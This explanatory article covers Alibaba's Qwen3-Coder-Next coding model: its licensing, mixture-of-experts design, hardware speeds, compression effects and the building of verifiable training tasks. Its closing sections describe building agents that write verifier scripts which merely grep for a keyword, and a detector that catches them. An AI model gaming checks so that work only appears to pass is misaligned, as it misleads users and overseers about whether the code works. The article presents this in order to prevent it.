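# Qwen3-Coder-Next: Alibaba's open-weight coding model of February 2026

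## What Alibaba released, and what "open-weight" means

Qwen3-Coder-Next is a large language model for programming. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released it on 3 February 2026 for anyone to download. The team designed it for coding agents, in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes the task. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Pushing Small Hybrid Models on Agentic Coding*, reports a score of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. It also stresses the model's low running cost, since the model uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. Alibaba has released several newer models since, so the February scores show how well small downloadable models performed in early 2026.

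### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model is a very large mathematical function. The numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, are set during training. Text enters the function as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters and often whole short words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. Models generate both poems and shell commands this way. According to Qwen's model card, the page of basic facts that accompanies a download, Qwen3-Coder-Next natively handles up to 262,144 tokens at once, or roughly 26,000 lines of code at about ten tokens per line.

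Training happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from worked examples of the behaviour its makers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Alibaba published the model at two points in its training. Qwen's card for the base model lists pretraining as its only stage, and this version mainly suits people who want to do the later training themselves. The instruction-tuned model (the "instruct" version) has also been through the later stages and can follow requests without further training. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, showed about 1.2 million downloads of the instruct version in a month, compared with about 9,000 of the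 base model.

### One bug fix, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into a coding agent, a developer puts it inside a scaffold, also called a harness. This is ordinary software that describes a set of tools to the model, scans its output for tool calls (structured instructions to use one of those tools), carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. Claude Code, Cline and Alibaba's Qwen Code are scaffolds.

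In an invented example, a web shop shows its products ten to a page, and a customer complains that the newest product never appears. The scaffold sends the model this bug report and a list of tools for searching the code, reading files, editing files and running commands. The model first outputs a tool call to search for the word "page". The scaffold runs the search and returns one hit, a function named `page_count`, which divides the number of products by ten and drops the remainder. With 101 products, the function gives 10 pages instead of 11, so the last product isn't shown on any page.

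The model's next tool call edits the function so that it always adds one page. Another call runs the project's tests, and one fails because the function now gives 11 pages for exactly 100 products, with the last page empty. The scaffold adds the error message to the text, and the model uses it to produce a new edit that rounds up instead of adding one, so that 101 products give 11 pages and 100 products give 10. The tests pass on the next run. The model then writes a closing message with no tool call, and the scaffold stops.

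Real runs can be much longer. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 300 turns for its benchmark tests.

The check that caught the wrong edit is called a unit test. It is a few lines of code that call one function with a known input and compare the result with the right answer. A programmer who had fixed the same bug by hand would probably add a second test, for 101 products, and then open a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code repository that the project's maintainers can discuss, reject or merge. A good pull request links to the bug report it addresses (called an "issue" on the code-hosting site GitHub).

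Pull requests of this kind are also useful for training, because each one contains a problem, a known solution and a way to check other solutions. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen team turned them into about 800,000 practice tasks for agents.

### Where the model came from

The team took the pretrained base of Qwen3-Next, a general-purpose model of September 2025 with the same 80 billion parameters, and trained it further on code and on records of agents at work. Qwen3-Next was already under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the tag on its Hugging Face page, but it was less thoroughly documented. A user, Gmc2, asked on that page in September whether a full report would follow (*Will there be dedicated technical report for Qwen3-Next?*), and Cao and colleagues still cited a blog post for the model in 2026.

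Qwen3-Coder-Next follows Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct of July 2025, which is six times as large. The older model's name gives its size: 480 billion parameters in all, 35 billion active for each token. Cao and colleagues call it their last flagship coder model, and they also used it as a teacher for the new one. It rewrote messy web pages into clean text, composed questions and answers from web documents, and generated the agent runs that Qwen3-Coder-Next learned from during mid-training, the large-scale stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Anyone who runs Qwen3-Coder-Next benefits from the larger model without having to run it, but a laboratory that wanted to repeat the recipe would need a teacher of similar strength.

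### Open-weight and open source

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights. The training data and training code may be public or secret. With the weights, a company can run the model on its own machines without sending its source code to an outside provider. It can also fine-tune the model on its own projects and keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a model behind an API (a paid connection to the provider's servers) can change or withdraw it.

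"Open source" is an older, stricter term from ordinary software. It means that the source code, the form in which programmers work on a program, is public under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Weights are more like a finished program than source code, because nobody edits 80 billion numbers by hand. The comparison isn't perfect, since fine-tuning a model is much easier than changing a finished program.

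The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Qwen3-Coder-Next meets the condition on parameters but falls well short of the one on training code. It is therefore an open-weight model whose weights carry an open source licence, but not an open source AI system.

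Even Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers use "open-weight" and "open-source" loosely. Cao and colleagues call the model "open-weight" in their abstract but list it under "Open-source Models" in their results.

### What Alibaba published and what it kept

Qwen's GitHub page, in a copy from June 2026, lists four versions of the model: the instruct model, the base model, and two compressed versions of the instruct model, FP8 and GGUF. FP8 stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which roughly halves the download. GGUF is a file format for programs such as llama.cpp that run models on personal computers, usually with the parameters rounded even more coarsely. The February announcement already cited a technical report, and the version on the preprint server arXiv is dated 28 February.

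| Part of the work | What an outsider can get |
|---|---|
| Weights | Base, instruct and compressed versions, from Hugging Face and from Alibaba's own site ModelScope |
| Software to run the model | Public programs such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp |
| Training method | A stage-by-stage account in the technical report |
| Practice tasks | Statistics and a description of how the team built them; no download link on the GitHub page |
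| Training code | No link on the GitHub page; the system that ran the agents in parallel is "internal" |
| Fine-tuning data | A description; part of it comes from "in-house proprietary corpora" |
| Specialist models that the team merged into the final one | A description; none in the download table |

The practice tasks are probably the most valuable thing outsiders lack. Each consists of a bug report, a working copy of the software for reproducing the bug, and a script that checks the fix. Chen and colleagues explain in detail how they built these environments and store the finished ones in Alibaba Cloud's container registry, a service that holds ready-to-run software. An outsider could apply the method to public pull requests, or begin with the open datasets the team used as starting points for further tasks, but would still have to repeat the expensive work of building the environments.

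Cao and colleagues write that mid-training used "trillions of tokens", about 600 billion of them from whole code repositories, and that training took less total compute than frontier proprietary models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Neither statement is enough to calculate the processor hours or the cost of training.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models audited Alibaba's disclosures about the wider Qwen3 family in its *Alibaba Transparency Report* of December 2025. The center scores developers on what they disclose, with one point per question. Alibaba got points on three of the report's first sixteen questions, which cover data: the sources of its synthetic data, the purpose of that data, and the overall size of the training set. It got no points on the others, including how it acquires data, which public datasets it uses and how its web crawling works.

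That audit predates Qwen3-Coder-Next, so its score shouldn't be assumed to apply to the new model. Cao and colleagues disclose more in places. They name GitHub and Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) as main sources, say they updated the corpus up to 30 September 2025, and identify the model that wrote much of the synthetic text. But these details aren't enough to determine whether a particular repository was used in training.

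### What Apache 2.0 allows

According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next delivers solid coding performance in a compact package*, the model is available under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may run, change and share the model, and sell products built on it, without paying Alibaba, asking permission or publishing their changes. The licence also lets users rely on any contributors' patents that the released work would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses this protection.

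People who redistribute the model only have to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence grants no rights to Alibaba's trademarks and provides no warranty, so a company bears the loss itself if bad code from the model makes its product fail. It lists no forbidden uses, and its terms are the same for companies of any size or revenue. Alibaba can't revoke the rights of anyone who keeps to the terms, so the February weights stay free to use whatever it does with later models.

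### How the terms have changed since

Alibaba has not always used Apache 2.0 for its open-weight models. In 2024, for instance, it released the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 under a research licence that rules out commercial use. From Qwen3 in April 2025 onwards, it released its downloadable models under Apache 2.0, but in August 2026 it again attached conditions to some new ones. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B is under Apache 2.0, but the far larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has its own licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, firms that sell access to the model or sell AI work assistants need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months. The Next Web's *Alibaba wants to charge the biggest users of its 'open' AI model* describes the plan to charge large users as a break with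 Alibaba's earlier practice and traces it to a rival, Moonshot, which had asked for a share of revenue from big users of its Kimi K3.

Later that month, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under the Qwen Community License 1.0 rather than Apache 2.0. The licence text on the model's Hugging Face page begins much like a permissive software licence, then adds two conditions. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently. A company needs a separate licence before any commercial use if it or an affiliate sells access to language models or sells an "AI Work Assistant", defined as a product mainly for AI-assisted coding or office work. Purely internal use is exempt.

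The second condition applies regardless of revenue, and it covers the business for which Alibaba built Qwen3-Coder-Next. A three-person start-up can sell a coding assistant based on Qwen3-Coder-Next without owing Alibaba anything, but it would need Alibaba's agreement before selling one based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A bank whose own programmers use either model internally needs no agreement. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is open-weight because anyone can download it, but its licence is not open source because it treats some lines of business differently from others.

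Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, its flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers can use the model through Alibaba's own apps or pay for API access, where a million tokens cost $1.50 as input and $4.50 as output. Alibaba had kept flagships closed before, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, so this was partly a return to that practice after it released the Qwen3.8-Max weights in August.

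The small models have fared better. On 4 December 2026, TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported the release of weights for a model that, like Qwen3-Coder-Next, uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. Qwen's model page carries the Apache 2.0 tag, so the start-up with the coding assistant could build on this model, too, without asking permission. The page lists 57 billion parameters, not the 35 billion in the name, probably because the larger figure includes extra components that TechNode lists separately from the language model.

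## Eighty billion parameters, three billion active

In its announcement, Alibaba counts Qwen3-Coder-Next among "small" models, although its weights take up about 160 GB at 16 bits each. The model is small in the number of parameters it uses for each token, which is only about 3 billion of its 80 billion. It still has to keep the other 77 billion in memory, because it may use different ones for the next token.

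### One token's path through the model

Suppose the agent in the web-shop example is reading the name `page_count` and has reached the token "count". The model looks the token up in a table to get a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers. The vector then goes through 48 layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "count" can come to reflect that this function counts pages. The layer then processes the vector without reference to other tokens. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

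Qwen's model card describes the 48 layers as twelve identical groups of four. In each group, three layers use Gated DeltaNet to bring in information from earlier tokens, and the fourth uses gated attention. Every layer then applies a mixture of experts.

### How a router chooses experts

In a dense model, every token goes through all of the layers' parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that selects a few of them for each token. In each layer of Qwen3-Coder-Next, the router selects 10 of 512 experts for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert.

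The router is a matrix that turns the token's vector x into 512 scores, one per expert. The layer keeps the ten highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. If sᵢ is the score of expert i, its weight is

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the ten chosen experts. With only two chosen experts, for example, scores of 2 and 1 would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The output of the layer is then

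y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) + σ(u·x) E₀(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and E₀(x) is the output of the shared expert. The factor σ(u·x) is a number between 0 and 1 that turns the shared expert up or down for each token. The layer never runs the remaining 502 experts, and nearly all of the saving comes from this.

The router and the experts are trained together, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next*, the post that introduced the design, describes two remedies. The team balanced the load across experts during training and set the router's starting values so that its early choices were unbiased. *Qwen3-Next* also reports that training error kept falling as the team added experts while holding the number of active ones fixed. Earlier Qwen3 models had 128 experts per layer and used 8 of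 them.

Alibaba has kept the layout in at least one later model. According to *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has 48 layers in a three-to-one mix and 512 experts, 10 of them active, plus a shared expert, though its attention layers use sparser attention.

### Where the parameters are

An expert consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 512 numbers, or about 3.1 million parameters. Multiplying by 512 experts and 48 layers gives 77.3 billion, so the experts make up almost the whole model. The other layer sizes on the card lead to this approximate breakdown, in billions of parameters:

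| Part of the model | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 77.31 | 1.51 |
| Shared experts | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Gated attention | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Routers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vocabulary tables | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Total | 79.67 | 3.56 |

The total matches the 79.7 billion listed on the page of *Qwen3 Coder Next NVFP4 GB10*, a compressed version of the model. The "3 billion" is rounded down from about 3.2 billion without the vocabulary tables, or 3.6 billion with the output table. Using the rounded figures, 3.75% of the parameters are active (3 ÷ 80). More than half of the active parameters are outside the routed experts, so using 5 experts instead of 10 would save only about a fifth of the computation.

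Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Qwen3-Coder-Next therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token for its weights, compared with 160 billion for a dense model of the same total size.

### Attention keeps every token

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the keys of all tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the output:

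o = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, 256 in this model. Each layer uses several sets of these vectors, called heads, in parallel. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with each token, but because every earlier token keeps its own entry, the model can copy an exact function name from 100,000 tokens back.

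In gated attention, the layer also computes a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token and multiplies the output by it. The gate can reduce a head's contribution to almost nothing when the head's output isn't useful. Without a gate this is difficult, because the weights wᵢ always add up to 1. In practice much of the weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

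*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared over 30 variants of the idea on test models with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average in an ungated model and 4.8% in a gated one. The best gate lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.03 to 5.76. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%.

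### Gated DeltaNet keeps a summary of fixed size

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, replaced the growing store with a single matrix S, the state, which the layer updates at every token t:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The layer reads from the state by multiplying it by the query: oₜ = Sₜ qₜ. It computes α and β from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

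As a simplified example, suppose the state holds the value 30 under the key "timeout", and the agent then reads a line of code that sets the timeout to 60. With α = 1 and β = 1, the term in brackets erases the 30 and the last term writes 60. With β = 0.5, the update goes halfway and leaves 45. Linear attention, a simpler method, only adds, so it would leave 90. The factor α fades everything in the state at once, which is useful when the agent moves on to an unrelated file.

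Gated DeltaNet's weakness is its limited capacity. In this model, each head's state is a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, which can hold at most 128 keys without interference. After that, new entries blur old ones. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could retrieve a number hidden in an essay. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92.2% of the time with 4,000 tokens of text but only 29.6% with 8,000, although 8,000 tokens was also twice its training length. In tests of looking up facts in real documents, it averaged 30.6%, against 37.0% for a model with ordinary attention. Two hybrids that combined Gated DeltaNet with attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens averaged 39.0% and 40.1%.

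The Qwen team combines DeltaNet layers with full attention layers, rather than with layers that attend only to recent tokens. Alibaba Cloud reports that this three-to-one mix consistently beat models built from only one type of layer. The mix makes sense for a coding agent because the attention layers can retrieve exact details, while the DeltaNet layers handle much of the remaining processing with compute per token that doesn't rise with the length of the text.

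### What long texts cost

Each attention layer has 16 query heads but only 2 key heads and 2 value heads, each with 256 numbers. It therefore stores 1,024 numbers per token, or 2,048 bytes at 16 bits per number. The 12 attention layers together need about 24.6 kilobytes per token, so the maximum of 262,144 tokens takes 6.4 GB. If all 48 layers used the same kind of attention, they would need 25.8 GB.

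Each DeltaNet layer has 32 state matrices. Across all 36 layers, these matrices hold about 19 million numbers, or 38 MB at 16 bits each, however much the agent has read. The attention store grows with each token and passes that size after 1,536 tokens.

Attention also adds computation. For each earlier token, the 12 attention layers need roughly 200,000 operations to compare it with the new token and add its weighted value. By about 30,000 tokens, this adds up to 6 billion operations, as many as the weights require. At 262,144 tokens it reaches about 52 billion, a quarter of what a model with 48 attention layers would need. The count of 3 billion active parameters is therefore a good guide to the work per token only on short texts, and it greatly understates the work on very long ones.

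### Little computation, but a lot of memory

Qwen3-Coder-Next is compact in the sense that it does little computation per token. It still needs a lot of memory, because all 80 billion parameters have to be available. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take 160 GB. Some programs show this as 149 because they count in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes. Storing the parameters at 8 bits takes 80 GB, and 4 bits would take 40 GB.

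Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because the format includes extra numbers to scale groups of parameters back to their proper range, and the people who make the files often leave sensitive parts uncompressed. GadflyII, a Hugging Face user whose 4-bit version had about 79,000 downloads in a month, left the routers, the DeltaNet layers and the output matrix at 16 bits, which brought the total to 45 GB. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, recommends about 46 GB of memory for its 4-bit version and 85 GB for its 8-bit version.

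Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model from April 2026, has fewer parameters in total than Qwen3-Coder-Next but uses all 27 billion of them for each token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists its weights at 51.8 gibibytes in 16-bit form and 28.8 in 8-bit form, or about 56 and 31 GB. A 4-bit version takes about 21 GB, according to desigeek's *benchmarking coding models* (2026).

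| | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 80 billion | 27 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 3 billion | 27 billion |
| Operations per token for the weights | 6 billion | 54 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 160 GB | 56 GB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 80 GB | 31 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 45 GB | 21 GB |

The dense model does nine times as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3-Coder-Next but needs less than half the memory. The 4-bit dense model fits on a 32 GB graphics card, but Qwen3-Coder-Next does not. A machine with plenty of fairly slow memory can hold Qwen3-Coder-Next and will run it faster than the dense model.

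### Speeds on local machines

When one person uses a model, the main limit on speed is usually how fast the chip can read the weights from memory, since it has to read every active parameter again for each token. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) gives the example of a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Its weights take 38 GB, so a computer that reads 400 GB per second can produce only 10 or 11 tokens per second. With a mixture of experts, the chip reads much less per token, which helps most on computers with large but slow memory.

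NVIDIA's DGX Spark is such a computer, a desktop whose processor and graphics chip share 128 GB of memory. *HOW-TO: Run Qwen3-Coder-Next on Spark* (eugr, 2026), a guide on NVIDIA's forum, tested the 8-bit version on release day. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, a later post there, compared two programs at 4 bits. *Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B in Three Modes* used an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card with 96 GB of its own memory, in a computer with an AMD EPYC server processor. All three document their settings, but each reports on one person's machine.

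| Hardware | Version and software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 8-bit, vLLM | 43 |
| DGX Spark | 4-bit, Ollama | 59 |
| DGX Spark | 4-bit, vLLM | 75 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4-bit, ik_llama.cpp, all weights on the card | 85 |
| RTX PRO 6000 and EPYC 9175F | 4-bit, ik_llama.cpp, experts in main memory | 59 |
| EPYC 9175F without graphics card | 16-bit, llama.cpp | 7.6 |

Memory speed explains the 8-bit result fairly well. The DGX Spark reads at most 273 GB per second, which would allow about 76 tokens per second with 3.6 GB of active weights. Qwen3-Coder-Next reached a little over half of that. For a dense 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 8.5 tokens per second. A reply in the forum thread lists 7 for such a model, about a sixth of Qwen3-Coder-Next's speed.

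The model slows only gradually as the text gets longer. In the *HOW-TO*, speed fell from 43 to 37 tokens per second with 32,768 tokens of earlier text. By extrapolation, reading a full attention store of 6.4 GB for every token would roughly halve the speed. The run took about 92 GB of memory, which left room for only about 60,000 tokens with the attention software that vLLM chose by default. The guide recommends FlashInfer instead, which fits about 170,000 tokens into the same memory, still less than the model's full context.

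A mixture of experts can also run with most of its weights off the graphics card. In the setup with a graphics card and a server processor, the experts were in main memory and only about 1.5 GB of weights remained on the card, but the model still ran at 69% of its full speed. A card with far less memory could therefore run the model if the computer has about 45 GB of main memory to spare, although most desktop computers have much slower main memory than this 12-channel server.

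Dense models can partly catch up through speculative decoding. A fast method drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights only once. A user in the forum thread *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark* reports 38 to 40 tokens per second for a dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in coding and 23 to 25 in chat. This is weaker evidence than the tests above, but it suggests the dense model can be fast enough for an agent on the same machine. Mixtures of experts can benefit too, though the drafted tokens may need different experts, in which case the model has to read more weights. *Measured inference benchmarks* found a gain of 81% on Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters.

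### How much compression hurts

Most of the speeds above come from compressed versions, so it matters how much accuracy compression loses. GadflyII compared the 4-bit version with the 16-bit original on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and the score dropped from 52.90% to 51.27%. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* gives a much higher score of 80.52% for the original on the same test. GadflyII presumably ran the questions under different conditions, so the drop of 1.63 points is more informative than either score. The test also measures general knowledge rather than coding.

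The coding tests of Qwen3-Coder-Next itself are noisier. Unsloth presents volunteer-run results on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Scores rose from 1 to 2 to 3 bits, and a 3-bit version came close to the 16-bit original. But a 4-bit version scored slightly above the original, and an 8-bit version scored below the 3-bit one. Unsloth concedes that these oddities may be due to chance. It also published the 3-bit version, so it has an interest in the result.

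desigeek's test of the dense Qwen3.6-27B gives an idea of how large chance effects can be. On 34 Python exercises, the model solved 26.5% at the first attempt with 16-bit weights, 44.1% with 8-bit weights and 41.2% with 4-bit weights. Compression seems to have helped a lot. Yet in a later series of runs, the same 8-bit model with the standard cache setting solved only 29.4%. A gap of 15 points between two versions means little if one version can differ from itself by that much. Another 4-bit file loaded normally and then produced nothing but punctuation, so it is worth trying a compressed file before relying on it.

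*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) offers better evidence, from the related Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It compared versions from 16 down to 4 bits on four sets of short programming problems. With up to 50 attempts allowed per problem, the spread between versions was 0.8 to 2.1 points on three of the sets and 4.0 points on the fourth, LiveCodeBench, where it was more than chance would explain. With a single attempt, the spread on one set was 5.2 points. A 4-bit Qwen3-Coder-Next probably loses a few points at most on problems like these.

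Agents are harder to judge, because compression can change how they work without changing how often they succeed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran four other coding models in a loop where they could test their programs and try again. None lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, but the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, went from solving problems mostly on the first try to solving them mostly after repeated tries. Speed can also affect the score directly. In *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (Schwartz, 2026), 8-bit and 5-bit versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved more tasks than the 16-bit version in the same file format, which timed out much more often.

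### The cost of a finished task

A user who pays for results cares about the cost per solved task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. An attempt that costs 10 cents and succeeds 70% of the time comes to about 14 cents per solved task, while one that costs 8 cents and succeeds half the time comes to 16 cents.

The number of active parameters exaggerates the saving, even before accounting for success rates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports about 155 tokens per second on a single H100, a data-centre chip, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active ones, and about 46 for a dense 32-billion-parameter model. The dense model uses ten times as many parameters per token but is only 3.4 times slower. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* tested many requests at once and found that Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B had 2.5 times the throughput of a dense 32-billion-parameter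 model and used 2.83 times less energy per token.

This is partly because a busy server processes many users' tokens together. Different tokens use different experts, so the server has to read a large share of the model, whereas one read of a dense model's weights serves every user. Alibaba Cloud's figures for Qwen3-Next fit this pattern at short context lengths. At 4,000 tokens, it generated text nearly 4 times as fast as the dense Qwen3-32B. Beyond 32,000 tokens, it was more than 10 times as fast, and its small attention store probably accounts for much of the difference.

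The number of steps matters as much as the price of each token. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the average run of the team's software-engineering specialist grew from 50 turns to 130 during reinforcement learning. Results improved as the runs grew longer, but the extra turns offset part of the saving. If a dense model could fix the same bug in 50 turns of similar length, a model that took 130 would need 2.6 times as many tokens, enough to cancel most of a 2.5- to 3.4-fold advantage per token.

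Long runs also make prefix caching important. The software keeps its stored results between turns so that the model doesn't have to reread the same text. Suppose each of the 130 turns adds 1,000 tokens. With caching, the model reads 130,000 tokens in total, compared with about 8.5 million if it starts from the beginning every turn. At the roughly 3,000 tokens per second that the *HOW-TO* measured for reading on a DGX Spark, this takes 43 seconds with caching and 47 minutes without it.

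According to the guide, vLLM left prefix caching off with the settings on Qwen's model card and labelled it experimental for this design. Gated DeltaNet makes prefix caching harder because the software can't cut a running summary back to an earlier point as it can a list of stored tokens. It has to save copies of the summary along the way. With 32,768 tokens already in the context, a follow-up message of 2,048 tokens took 0.95 seconds to process with caching and 10.6 seconds without.

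Other software choices have effects of a similar size. *Measured inference benchmarks* recorded a combined 60 tokens per second for Qwen3-Coder-Next in Ollama with eight simultaneous requests on a DGX Spark, hardly more than for one request, and 289 in vLLM. Such figures varied by up to 30% between runs. *Hibana* (2026) describes a program that stores each agent's state between turns and drafts several tokens at a time. On one DGX Spark, with Qwen and Nemotron models of up to 125 billion parameters, it completed up to 3.4 times as many agent tasks per hour as established programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp, a difference about as large as the speed difference between the sparse and the dense model on the H100.

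## What counts as a verifiable task, and what the 800,000 are

Alibaba Cloud credits the model's ability to fix bugs to training on "large collections of verifiable coding tasks", without giving a number. Press reports put the number of tasks at 800,000, but the Qwen team built two collections of about that size, one from real pull requests and the other by inserting bugs into working code.

### The parts of a task

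A coding task is verifiable if a program can check whether an attempt has solved it. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) lists what a bug-fixing task needs: a repository with faulty code, a description of the fault in ordinary language, and tests that show whether the fault is gone. The agent gets the code and the description, and its changes count as a fix if they then pass the tests.

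The tests can only do this if the code runs, so a task also needs an environment with the right operating system, language version and libraries. The Qwen team stores each environment as a Docker image, a snapshot of a ready-to-run system, so that every attempt can start from a fresh copy.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MEnvAgent*, write the requirement as a formula. Let R be the repository with the bug, R_fix the same repository after the human fix, S the environment and T the test configuration. The function ε is 0 if the tests pass and 1 if they fail. A valid task must satisfy

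ε(R, S, T) = 1 and ε(R_fix, S, T) = 0

The first condition excludes tests that always pass, and the second excludes environments where every test fails whatever the agent does, for example because a library is missing.

### One pull request becomes a task

Suppose the programmer at the web shop fixes the page count by hand and opens a pull request that changes two files. In one, `page_count` now returns `ceil(products / 10)`, where `ceil` rounds up. In the other, a new test checks that 101 products give 11 pages. The pull request links to the customer's bug report, which can serve as the problem statement.

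The SWE-Universe pipeline of Chen and colleagues first drops pull requests that overlap with known benchmarks. A language model then splits the remaining changes into a test patch and a fix patch, each a list of line changes that software can apply or undo. Here the test patch contains the new test and the fix patch contains the new formula. The pipeline discards any pull request without tests.

Next, a building agent receives the repository with the test patch applied but the bug still in place. It has a command line, a tool that applies the fix patch, and a tool that undoes it. The agent installs the shop's libraries and writes the verifier, a script called `evaluation.sh`. The script can run the programmer's test or, if that test is hard to run by itself, a new one that the agent writes.

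The script's result is its exit code, the number any program returns when it ends. Zero means success and anything else means failure. This convention is the same for every programming language, so the pipeline needs no special code for Python or Rust. The scripts average 28 lines, ranging from 19 for Rust to 46 for C and C++, probably because C and C++ projects are more awkward to compile.

When the agent submits its script, the pipeline runs it on both versions of the shop. The script should fail on the buggy version and pass on the repaired one. If it fails on both, perhaps because a library is missing, the agent gets the result and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. On a set of pull requests held out for testing, retrying raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

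### Verifiers that don't run the code

A script can fail before the fix and pass after it without running the shop's code. It could use `grep`, a command that searches text, to check the source file for the word "ceil", which appears only in the repaired version.

Such a script is useless for judging anyone else's solution. In the table below, `//` divides and drops the remainder.

| What `page_count` returns | Correct? | Search for "ceil" | Test with 101 products | Tests with 100 and 101 products |
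|---|---|---|---|---|
| `products // 10` (the bug) | No | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `ceil(products / 10)` (the human fix) | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `(products + 9) // 10` | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `ceil(products / 10) + 1` | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| `products // 10 + 1` | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The text search rejects a correct solution that uses different arithmetic and passes a wrong one that contains the right word. A model trained on such tasks would learn to write code that looks like a fix, whether or not it works.

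Chen and colleagues give a real example of each type of verifier. For a login bug in a JavaScript project, the script ran tests that the project's programmers had written. For a bug in glyphsLib, a Python library for font files, the agent wrote new tests that send made-up objects through the faulty code. For a bug in a Scala project, the script only searched the source with `grep`. The pipeline accepts scripts like the first two because they run the program, and rejects scripts like the third.

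A language model, which the paper calls a hacking detector, makes this decision by reading each script while the agent is still working. If it finds a text search in place of a real test, the attempt fails and the agent has to find another way. Checking at this point saves tasks that a check at the end would throw out. The detector is the same fine-tuned model that splits the patches and builds the environments, so it may miss the kinds of shortcut it tends to produce.

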